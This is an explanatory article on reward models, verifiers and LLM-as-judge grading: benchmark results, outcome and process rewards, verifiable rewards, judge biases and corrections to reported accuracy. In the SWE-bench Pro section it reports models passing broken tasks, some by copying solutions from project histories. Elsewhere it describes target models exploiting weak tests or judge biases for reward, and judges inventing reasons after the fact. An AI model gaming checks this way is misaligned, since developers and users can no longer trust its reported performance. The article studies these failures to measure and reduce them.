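| Focus | 495 | Prompts that produce off-topic answers | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | A manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The reward model averages 84.1 largely because its scores on Safety and Focus are close to perfect. On the three domains that test correctness most directly (factuality, precise instructions and math), it averages 76.2. The judge scores clearly higher in math, which suggests that recognising a correct solution depends partly on being able to solve the problem. Similarly, Malik and colleagues found that the reward models they trained from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model that is strong at mathematics, outperformed ones ten times larger on the math questions.

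More recent figures show only patchy progress. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for about two dozen reward models and judges on PPE and RewardBench 2, many of them copied from earlier work. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B leads on PPE's correctness questions with 75.1%, but most of the others still score between 60% and 64%. Results also differ between the two benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward both score 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but only 54.8 and 63.2 on PPE correctness. A developer who needs correct answers should therefore look at the scores for the relevant subject rather than an overall average.

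Accuracy also depends on the kind of error. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests models on computer-checkable proofs and reports accuracy separately for each type of faulty proof. Five of the seven specialised judge models in its results scored 94% or more when the faulty proof contained inserted Python code, but none of the seven scored above 22% when it was merely verbose.

Asking people to rate correctness separately doesn't solve the problem. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that for 42% of HelpSteer2 answers, different people's correctness ratings were at least two points apart on a 0–4 scale. The figure for helpfulness was 43%, so raters found correctness hardly any easier to agree on. Labels that come from a known answer or a test avoid this disagreement.

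### Outcome and process reward models

The two main kinds of verifier differ in what their training labels describe. An *outcome reward model* learns from a label for whether the final answer is right, as in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe and colleagues (2021). A *process reward model* learns from a label on each step of the solution, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues (2023).

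An outcome reward model turns its score into a probability, p = σ(r(x, y)). With v = 1 for a right final answer and v = 0 for a wrong one, its loss is

loss = −[v log p + (1 − v) log(1 − p)]

When the model assigns p = 0.8 to an answer, the loss is 0.22 if the answer is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. Over many answers that the model can't distinguish, the average loss is lowest when p equals the share that are right.

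This loss also fixes the zero point of the scores, which the preference loss does not. Adding 1 to a score of 1.39, for example, would raise p from 0.8 to 0.92 and so change the loss. Scores for different questions are therefore comparable, and measures such as the Brier score apply to the probabilities. The probabilities can still be badly calibrated on new kinds of question, or on answers from a target model that makes different mistakes.

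For a process reward model, the answer y consists of steps y₁, …, y_T, and each step t has its own label vₜ. The model estimates pₜ, the probability that step t is correct given the question and the working so far, and the losses for the steps add up:

loss = −Σₜ [vₜ log pₜ + (1 − vₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

A developer can get one score for the whole answer by multiplying the step probabilities or taking the lowest one. The product is the probability that every step is correct, if each pₜ is the true probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are correct.

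Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can compare thousands of final answers with the accepted ones. But they don't show where a mistake occurred, and they count any solution with the right final answer as correct, even if the reasoning is wrong. Step labels give more precise information, but someone has to check each step.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Developers often use verifiers for the best-of-n selection described earlier. Suppose the target model works out the boiling point of water at the summit of Everest using the rule of thumb that it falls by about 1 °C for every 300 metres of altitude. The summit is at about 8,850 metres, so the boiling point falls by about 29.5 °C, to about 70 °C. The table shows four sampled answers with invented scores. The three steps are the rule, the height and the arithmetic.

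| Answer | Working | Result | Outcome score | Step scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All correct | 70 °C | 0.80 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Puts the summit at 4,500 m | 85 °C | 0.55 | 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Uses 1 °C per 600 m and a height of 18,000 m | 70 °C | 0.85 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Subtracts 29.5 from 100 and gets about 80 | 80 °C | 0.30 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.09 |

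The outcome reward model picks answer 3, where two errors cancel out, and the process reward model picks answer 1. A user who only wants the temperature gets the right one either way. The difference matters if the developer then trains the target model on the selected answer, because the model would learn a false rule and a false height from answer 3.

The benefit of selection depends on the target model as well as the verifier. If each answer is right with probability q, independently of the others, then at least one of n answers is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.4 and n = 4, that is 87%, compared with 40% for a single answer. No verifier can do better than 87% here, because all four answers are wrong in the other 13% of cases.

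With two answers, the improvement has a simple formula. Both answers are right with probability q², and exactly one is right with probability 2q(1 − q). In the second case, a verifier that picks the right answer from such pairs with probability a succeeds a of the time. The chance of ending up with a right answer is therefore

q² + 2q(1 − q)a = q + 2q(1 − q)(a − ½)

If q is 0.4, selecting with PPE's best reward model, which is 69% accurate, raises the success rate from 40% to 49%. A perfect verifier would raise it to 64%, and a coin toss would leave it at 40%. If q is close to 0 or 1, even a perfect verifier adds little, because the two answers are usually both wrong or both right.

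In practice, the gains shrink as n grows. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* picked a correct answer to PPE's questions 51.2% of the time from two candidates, 56.2% from eight and 57.6% from 32. Some other models' accuracy levelled off or fell as n grew, which looks like the overoptimisation described earlier.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts its best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers per question on seven tasks, mostly in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

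Accuracy is a weaker guide to how well a reward model works in training. When Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 reward models, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because their developers had built them from a different language model than the one being trained. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

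### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Earlier research had found step labels more effective than outcome labels in mathematics. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, tested whether this also holds for everyday factual questions, treating each sentence of an answer as a step. Their data came from queries to a Chinese search engine, each with supporting documents and several candidate answers. One annotator marked whether each sentence matched the documents. A second annotator then checked whether it was true, using web searches and other references.

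The two judgements can differ. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when George Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the accompanying document gives 1949 as the novel's publication date. The answer 1949 seems to match the document, but he wrote the novel in 1948. A reward model that only learns to compare answers with documents would accept the wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues trained an outcome model, a process model and a third model that first judges whether a sentence matches the documents, then reasons about whether it is true. They used the F1 score to measure how well each model found false sentences. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are false with the share of false sentences that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1.

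| Model | F1 on false sentences | Finds the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Sentence labels | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Sentence labels with reasoning | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Sentence labels help, but all the scores are low. About 87% of the answers in the dataset were correct. If the share of correct sentences was similar, a model that flagged every sentence as false would have an F1 of about 0.23. The F1 comparison also puts the outcome model at a disadvantage, because it has to apply its single score for the whole answer to every sentence. The outcome model is better suited to finding the worst answer, and there it trails the process model by less than three percentage points.

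A reward model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. This is easiest to see in *generative reward models*, which write out reasons before giving a verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these reasons with the ones expert annotators gave for the same choices. GPT-5 split each annotator's explanation into separate points, and 19 language models each gave a verdict and a short list of reasons. Another language model then matched each model's reasons to the annotators' points, counting each reason at most once. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the annotators' points that were matched.

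One prompt asks for advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred response B, mainly because response A omits the name, exceeds the limit and uses hashtags. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 cited the missing name and the excessive length, and matched three of the annotators' four points. o3-mini praised B for using emoji and for describing its ads as "Under 100 Characters", and matched none of the four.

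Across the whole benchmark, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. "Accurate" means agreeing with the annotators' preferences, so the study doesn't measure how often models recognise true answers. A low consistency score also doesn't prove that a model's reasons were bad, since it may have found valid points that the annotators left out. And the reasons a model writes down may not have determined its verdict. Still, a model that accepts an answer's claim to be under the limit will probably misjudge an answer that makes the claim falsely.

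Training on verdicts alone seems to make this worse, since rationale consistency declined during such training in the same study. The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the annotators' reasons, so both were needed to earn any reward. Consistency rose from 25% to 37%. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, accuracy reached 82%, about 7 percentage points higher than with training on verdicts alone. The accuracy gain is better evidence than the consistency score because it doesn't depend on agreement with the annotators.

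*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product of two scores. Its model lists the differences between two answers, labels each as material (such as a factual error) or immaterial (such as length), then builds its criteria from the material ones. During training, only as many claims count as there are points in the reference list, so adding extra claims doesn't help.

Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers to test whether style sways the reward model. JudgeLRM, another generative reward model of the same size, scored 54.2%. In mathematics, JudgeLRM scored higher, with 86.4% against 75.9%. Listing the right differences doesn't seem to replace the ability to check a calculation.

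### Verifiable rewards

If a program can check an answer, a developer can use the result of the check as the reward instead of a learned reward model's score. Training this way is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. For math problems, the program typically compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it runs unit tests.

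A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the target model write a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is about 1.73 for each right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

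This avoids several problems with learned reward models. The developer doesn't need preference data, and a friendly tone or extra length can't raise the reward of a wrong answer. The long reply that gave 85 °C for Everest gets 0, and the short reply that gave 70 °C gets 1. Training also has no learned reward model to overoptimise.

The main limitation is that the method only works where there is a way to check the answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* points out that general conversation has no such source of truth and still depends on learned reward models. Factual questions fall in between, because many have a true answer but no simple program can compare a paragraph with it. A reward for correctness also leaves out everything else a user might want. When Ma and colleagues trained target models on their sentence-level scores, they added a separate model for usefulness.

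A right-or-wrong reward also gives the target model nothing to learn from when every answer in a group has the same result. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every Aᵢ is 0. For a question that the target model gets right 5% of the time, this happens in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of groups. The model therefore often learns nothing from the hardest questions, where improvement would be most valuable.

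*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce this waste with a judge that estimates whether an answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. On the MATH benchmark, rewards from this judge trained the target model about as well as rewards from the answer key. On 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's rewards still improved the model somewhat, but less than the answer key did.

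The paper also recommends comparing any new reward with a random one, because Qwen models, which many of these experiments use, can improve even when the rewards are random. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from information about correctness.

Like an outcome reward model, a program that checks only the final answer can't detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. The Everest answer with two cancelling errors would get a reward of 1, and so would a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question. Frick and colleagues had the risk of lucky guesses in mind when they dropped questions with very few right answers from PPE. Over many questions, sound methods should still get more reward than lucky ones, but the reward for a single answer doesn't distinguish between them.

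### When the checker is wrong

Labels from a program are only as accurate as the program. If the reference answer for the Everest question is "70 °C" and the checker looks for that exact text, it will reject "343 K" and "158 °F", which are the same temperature. Malik and colleagues checked every math example in RewardBench 2 by hand because automatic answer extraction was brittle.

Unit tests have similar faults, as OpenAI found when it examined SWE-bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark. Its tasks come from the history of real software projects. A language model has to add a feature so that new, hidden tests pass and existing functions still work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro over an older benchmark, partly because the older one's material had increasingly leaked into models' training data. In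 July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

The audit began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the project's code. A researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group systematically reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

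The faults were of four main kinds, and they don't all distort scores in the same direction:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the prompt never mentioned, so they reject working solutions.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards behaviour that the tests don't accept.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the feature, so incomplete solutions pass.

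The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Wrongly accepted solutions may be harder to spot than wrongly rejected ones, since a passing test gives nobody a reason to look closer.

Judging by the scores, models seem to pass broken tasks often. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, guessed what the hidden tests required, or found the solutions elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because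 some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI's audit was about measuring models, but developers use the same kind of tests to label training data for verifiers and to compute verifiable rewards. What a faulty checker does to a verifier depends on the pattern of its errors. Suppose it passes a right answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, regardless of anything else about the answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, a verifier trained on the checker's labels learns

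P(pass) = s p + f(1 − p)

Suppose correct answers are labelled correct with probability s = 0.8, and incorrect answers are labelled correct with probability f = 0.1. A reward model trained on these labels then gives 0.73 to an answer whose true probability of being correct is p = 0.9, and 0.24 to one with p = 0.2. These probabilities are wrong, but the order stays the same as long as s is greater than f, so best-of-n selection still works.

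Real checkers make systematic errors, which can change how solutions are ranked. A test that requires a particular function name rejects every solution with another name, however good. A verifier trained on the test's labels will learn to check for the name, and a target model trained on the resulting rewards will learn to use it. Low-coverage tests are riskier in training because they give full reward to incomplete solutions. If incomplete solutions are easier to write, training will push the target model to produce more of them, and its measured success rate will rise.

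## Language models as graders of answers

Developers often use an LLM judge to grade free-text answers that no simple program can check. Judges make mistakes, and how many they make depends heavily on whether their prompt contains the right answer.

### One grading call

A judge's prompt is usually a template with gaps for the question and the answer. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 language models as judges, using templates with an instruction, grading criteria and a requested output format. For the Everest question, a call with such a template could go as follows:

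1. The instruction asks the judge to decide whether an answer is correct.
2. The template adds the question and the answer, here the long reply that gave 85 °C.
3. It may also add a rubric (such as "ignore the writing style and accept any temperature within 2 °C of the true one") or the reference answer, "about 70 °C".
4. The prompt asks for a short explanation, followed by the word "correct" or "incorrect" in double square brackets.
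5. The judge writes the explanation and the verdict.
6. An ordinary program finds the word in brackets and records 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect".

The explanation comes before the verdict so that it can influence the verdict. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on earlier ones.

Step 6 can fail even when the judge reaches a sensible verdict. Biskupski and Kleber tried four output formats on 15 question-answer pairs. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters mostly managed to put the verdict in brackets, or to include it in a JSON object (a standard text format with labelled fields) somewhere in the output. Only a few consistently returned the JSON object and nothing else, and asking for the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. At this stage, they dropped seven models whose outputs too rarely contained valid JSON. They kept Gemini 1.5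 Pro only by making their program tolerate missing closing brackets and stray spaces.

A developer also has to decide how to handle verdicts that the program can't read. Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 answers, fails 30 and returns 10 unreadable verdicts. The target model's reported accuracy is 60% if the developer counts the unreadable verdicts as failures and 67% if they are left out. Both figures are unreliable if the judge tends to break the format on a particular kind of answer, such as very long ones.

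Biskupski and Kleber found that GPT-4o and several open models with 32 billion parameters or more agreed well with human labels in the later rounds of their tests. The best prompt varied by model. But one person labelled all 534 test items, and most of the tasks were about detecting harmful or otherwise unwanted content, so the results provide little evidence about how well judges grade difficult factual questions.

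### Single answers, pairs and lists

Li and colleagues call grading one answer *pointwise*, grading two together *pairwise*, and grading more than two *listwise*. Only pointwise grading can directly measure a target model's accuracy. If both answers in a pair give the wrong boiling point, a pairwise judge that must choose will still pick one, and you can't tell from its choice that both are wrong. However, a pairwise judge doesn't need a fixed standard for what separates a 7 from an 8, and having both answers in the prompt can draw attention to where they disagree.

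The methods also differ in how many calls to the judge they need. Grading 16 answers one at a time takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generative reward models, explains that 15 comparisons are enough if the developer only wants the best answer. The judge compares the first two answers, then the winner with the third, and so on, so a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

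### Matching a reference and solving the problem

Grading a factual answer is mostly a matching task when the prompt includes a reference answer. For a question about a boiling point at altitude, the judge has to recognise that "343 K" and "about 70 °C" are the same temperature, but doesn't need to know how altitude affects boiling. Without a reference, the judge has to recall the boiling point or work it out. If it can't do either, it has to rely mostly on how plausible the answer sounds.

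JudgeBench tests grading of the second kind. Each pair contains one objectively correct answer and one incorrect answer to a hard question on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. Both answers come from the same language model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising a better model's style. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models when the benchmark appeared in 2024, did only slightly better than guessing. Judges have improved since then, and the generative reward model mentioned earlier reached 82% in 2026.

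Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured the effect of a reference more directly. They took answer pairs from three parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science) and asked each model to answer the question, pick the correct answer from the pair, and pick again with the true answer in the prompt. The table gives percentages averaged over the three subjects. The last column covers only questions the model answered correctly itself.

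| Judge | Solves the question | Right verdict, no reference | Right verdict, with reference | Wrong verdict on solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 66.7 | 94.5 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5 | 79.4 | 94.4 | 16.0 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B (trained as a judge) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 96.5 | 13.9 |

Guessing would give 50% in the two verdict columns. Giving Qwen2.5-32B the reference answer removed about five sixths of its wrong verdicts. It also nearly eliminated the difference between this model and the DeepSeek model of the same size, which is much better at solving the questions. Both results are consistent with most of the errors coming from not having the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter model still got 17% of verdicts wrong even with the reference answer, so small models can also fail at matching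 a response to the reference.

Figures for separate subjects show what happens when a judge can't solve the question. On graduate-level science, Qwen2.5-32B solved 46.1% of the questions and gave the right verdict on 62.7% of those. Its overall rate of right verdicts was 56.3%. If all three figures cover the same questions, its rate on the unsolved ones was

(0.563 − 0.461 × 0.627) / (1 − 0.461) ≈ 0.51

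which is no better than a coin toss. The same calculation for mathematics gives about 68%, perhaps because a judge can sometimes find a slip in someone else's working without being able to complete the solution itself.

The last column of the table shows judges failing on questions that they can solve, which is more surprising. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on the graph of y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B got 10 when it answered the question itself, but as a judge it praised an answer that gave 4 and rejected the one that gave 10. Sun and colleagues found that models solve problems less well while evaluating other answers than when they only answer the question.

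One remedy is to separate solving the problem from grading the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes having GPT-4 solve maths problems independently, then putting its solution into the grading prompt as the reference. In a small test, this cut the rate of failed judgements from 70% to 15%. If the judge's solution is wrong, though, it will be comparing correct answers with a wrong reference.

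Sun and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-7B to begin each judgement by solving the problem. Half of the reward was for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. For tasks without a right answer, such as creative writing, a scalar reward model assessed the solution. Wrong verdicts on solved questions fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, compared with 30.4% when only the verdict earned a reward. Accuracy on the correctness pairs, including programming and precise instructions, rose from 56.7% to 65.5%. Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse than it had been before training.

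### Where judges and reward models meet

The judges discussed so far range from ordinary language models with a grading prompt to models trained to grade. Developers can train a judge on verdicts written by people or by a stronger model, or with reinforcement learning, as Sun and colleagues did. When a judge's output serves as a reward for a target model, the judge is also a generative reward model. A *scalar* reward model, like the one used for InstructGPT, instead outputs a number directly. Many generative reward models write out their reasons first, but some produce only the verdict.

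The generative reward model that Wang and colleagues describe is one of the simplest. Its prompt contains the question and two answers, and it outputs a single label, A or B. If A is the preferred answer, the training loss is

loss = −log P(A | x, y_A, y_B) = −log σ(z_A − z_B)

where z_A and z_B are the network's raw scores for the two labels, assuming that no other label is possible. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for scalar reward models. The difference is in what the scores depend on. A scalar reward model computes r(x, y_A) without any information about the other answer, whereas z_A and z_B both depend on both answers.

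Wang and colleagues compute the reward for a single answer by comparing it with another answer twice, once in each order, and averaging the two probabilities that it is the better one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 0.7. The reward lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability that the answer is correct. It depends on the other answer, so a wrong answer can get a high reward if the other one is worse.

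Published comparisons of scalar and generative reward models often mix models of different sizes, built from different language models. Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training both types from the same language model on the same 400,000 preference pairs. They tested both on 1,000 pairs from the same collection as the training data and on two unfamiliar benchmarks, the original RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

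| Base model | Type | Familiar pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The scalar models were about 3 percentage points more accurate on familiar pairs, and the generative models were about 6 points more accurate on RewardBench. The generative models output only a label, so written reasoning can't explain their advantage there. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scalar models overfit, while the generative models' longer and more varied input makes training harder and so encourages them to learn more general patterns. Another possible reason is that only the generative models receive both answers at once. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

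Training technique also accounts for part of the gap. When Wang and colleagues added a language-modelling objective to the training of the 8-billion-parameter scalar model, it reached 77.4% on RewardBench, which closed more than half of the gap. The same change made the smaller scalar model worse. Their improved generative model, GRAM, first learns to write pairs of answers, which requires no preference labels, and then learns to choose between them. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.4% on familiar pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench.

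GRAM's training also uses *label smoothing*, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With Δ = z_A − z_B and a smoothing factor ε, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

With the first term alone, a larger Δ would always lower the loss. With the second term, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, so the target probability is 0.9 instead of 1 at Wang and colleagues' setting of ε = 0.1. This discourages extreme confidence in labels that may be wrong.

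Generative reward models that write reasons for their verdicts can learn to make up those reasons after the fact. As the earlier section described, training on verdicts alone lowered the agreement between models' reasons and those of human annotators. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models that list criteria, compare the answers on each one and then choose a winner. Training only on the choice of winner raised the accuracy of that choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%.

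Their remedy uses a second model that compares the two answers on one criterion at a time, without access to the final verdict. During training, the judge earns part of its reward by agreeing with this model and is also guided by high-quality lists of criteria. With both additions, the judge's accuracy was 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on individual criteria. Another language model organised the human feedback into the reference evaluations for this test, so the criterion scores may reflect some of its errors.

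Chen and colleagues built *RightDiff*, a judge that bases its criteria on the differences between two answers. They also prepared its training examples in a way that made it harder to write criteria that merely justified a favourite. A teacher model first listed the differences, then wrote the criteria from that list and the question, without access to the full answers. Once trained, the judge chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a target model on these choices instead of human preferences.

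### Order, length and other biases

A judge is biased if it changes its verdict because one answer is longer or comes first. This is different from an error of knowledge or arithmetic, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench to measure bias. They started with pairs of answers that people had compared, and had a language model rewrite them so that the worse answer gained a distracting feature and the better one lost it. To test for bias from answer order, they moved the worse answer to first place. They then measured how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong.

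The table gives these percentages for four prompted judges and one scalar reward model. "Majority claim" means the prompt included a statement that most people preferred the worse answer. The last column is the average across all the biases that apply to the model, 12 for the judges and nine for the scalar reward model.

| Model | Length | Order | Formatting | Majority claim | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
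| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 52.8 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 45.8 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 9.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 12.5 | – | 22.2 | – | 11.4 |

The stronger judges are less biased overall, but no model does best on everything. The scalar reward model can't have an order bias because it scores each answer separately. It was also much less sensitive to length than the prompted Qwen3-8B. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

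The percentages overstate the systematic effect of the biases, because rewriting an answer can also change a wrong verdict into a right one. Across the whole benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 22 points.

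Some of the tests are also hard to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues added a sentence stating the writer's race to the better answer, between 18% and 55% of the scalar reward models' correct choices became wrong. These errors could reflect prejudice learned from the training data, or a reasonable penalty for including a sentence irrelevant to the question.

JudgeBiasBench doesn't test whether judges favour their own style. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* compared judges' choices with people's and found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did. For Claude v1, the difference was about 25 points, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. A developer who compares two target models should still avoid using either as the only judge. A panel of different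 models is one alternative, although models trained on similar data may share preferences.

The standard remedy for order bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing the better answer would be 0.5 without the bias, and that coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds. The judge then chooses the better answer with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82 when it comes first and σ(−0.5) = 0.38 when it comes second. Li and colleagues describe a strict rule that declares a tie if the two verdicts disagree, as they often would here. Wang and colleagues instead average the two probabilities, which gives 0.60 here, close to the σ(0.5) = 0.62 of a judge without the bias. Either method doubles the number of judge calls.

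Other biases are harder to remove because no simple swap cancels them. Evaluators can statistically adjust the final scores for answer length. Developers can also instruct the judge to disregard length, order and model names, as Sun and colleagues do in one of their prompts, but they have to test whether the judge follows the instructions. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had a distracting feature, and report that this reduced bias while largely preserving accuracy. If a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, the target model can exploit any remaining bias to raise its reward without improving its answers.

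### Correcting a reported accuracy

When a developer only wants to know how often a target model is right, the judge doesn't need to be perfect, provided its error rates are known. A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of correct answers that it passes. Its *specificity*, c, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the target model's true accuracy is θ, the judge passes sθ correct answers and (1 − c)(1 − θ) incorrect ones, as shares of all answers. The reported accuracy is therefore

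q = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

With s = 0.95, c = 0.85 and θ = 0.30, the two terms are 0.285 and 0.105, so the judge's estimate of accuracy is 0.39. More than a quarter of the answers it passes are wrong. The estimate is too high because the target model gives far more wrong answers than right ones, so there are more answers the judge can wrongly pass than answers it can wrongly fail. At a true accuracy of 0.75, the two kinds of error would cancel out.

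To recover θ, expand the formula and collect the terms with θ:

q = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)θ

θ = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.39 − 0.15)/0.80 = 0.30. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same relationship in terms of a model's failure rate and compares several ways of estimating that rate.

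The formula has no solution if s + c = 1, because the judge then passes right and wrong answers equally often and its verdicts contain no information about correctness. The closer s + c is to 1, the more the formula magnifies errors in q. Dividing by 0.80 makes an error 1.25 times as large, but with s = 0.65 and c = 0.55, the divisor is 0.20 and the error becomes five times as large. The formula can also return an impossible accuracy. If the judge passes 12% of a very weak model's answers, the estimate is (0.12 − 0.15)/0.80, or about −4%. Evaluators usually report 0 instead, but a value far out of range suggests that s or c is wrong.

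The values of s and c are estimates from a sample of answers that people have labelled, so they are uncertain. If the true specificity is 0.85 but the estimate is 0.90, the corrected accuracy is 0.34 instead of 0.30. With an estimate of 0.80, the corrected accuracy is 0.25.

This uncertainty can remove most of the benefit of using a judge. Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen answers, 30 right and 70 wrong, and the judge alone grades 10,000 more. The corrected estimate then has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.041, only slightly better than the 0.046 from averaging the human labels alone. Grading more answers with the judge wouldn't help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

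*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels more efficiently and doesn't require separate estimates of s and c. It takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one. Suppose the judge passes 39% of the 10,000 answers, and in the small sample of 100 the judge passes 39 and people pass 30. The estimate is then 0.39 − 0.09 = 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.034 at the error rates above.

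Shen and colleagues propose estimating θ, s and c together by finding the values that best fit both sets of labels. They limit s and c to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which adds a small bias but reduces random error. In their experiments, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

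All of these corrections assume that the human-labelled sample is representative. A judge's error rates usually vary with the difficulty of the question, so rates measured on easy questions won't be right for hard ones. Shen and colleagues therefore also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated the error rates for each group. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

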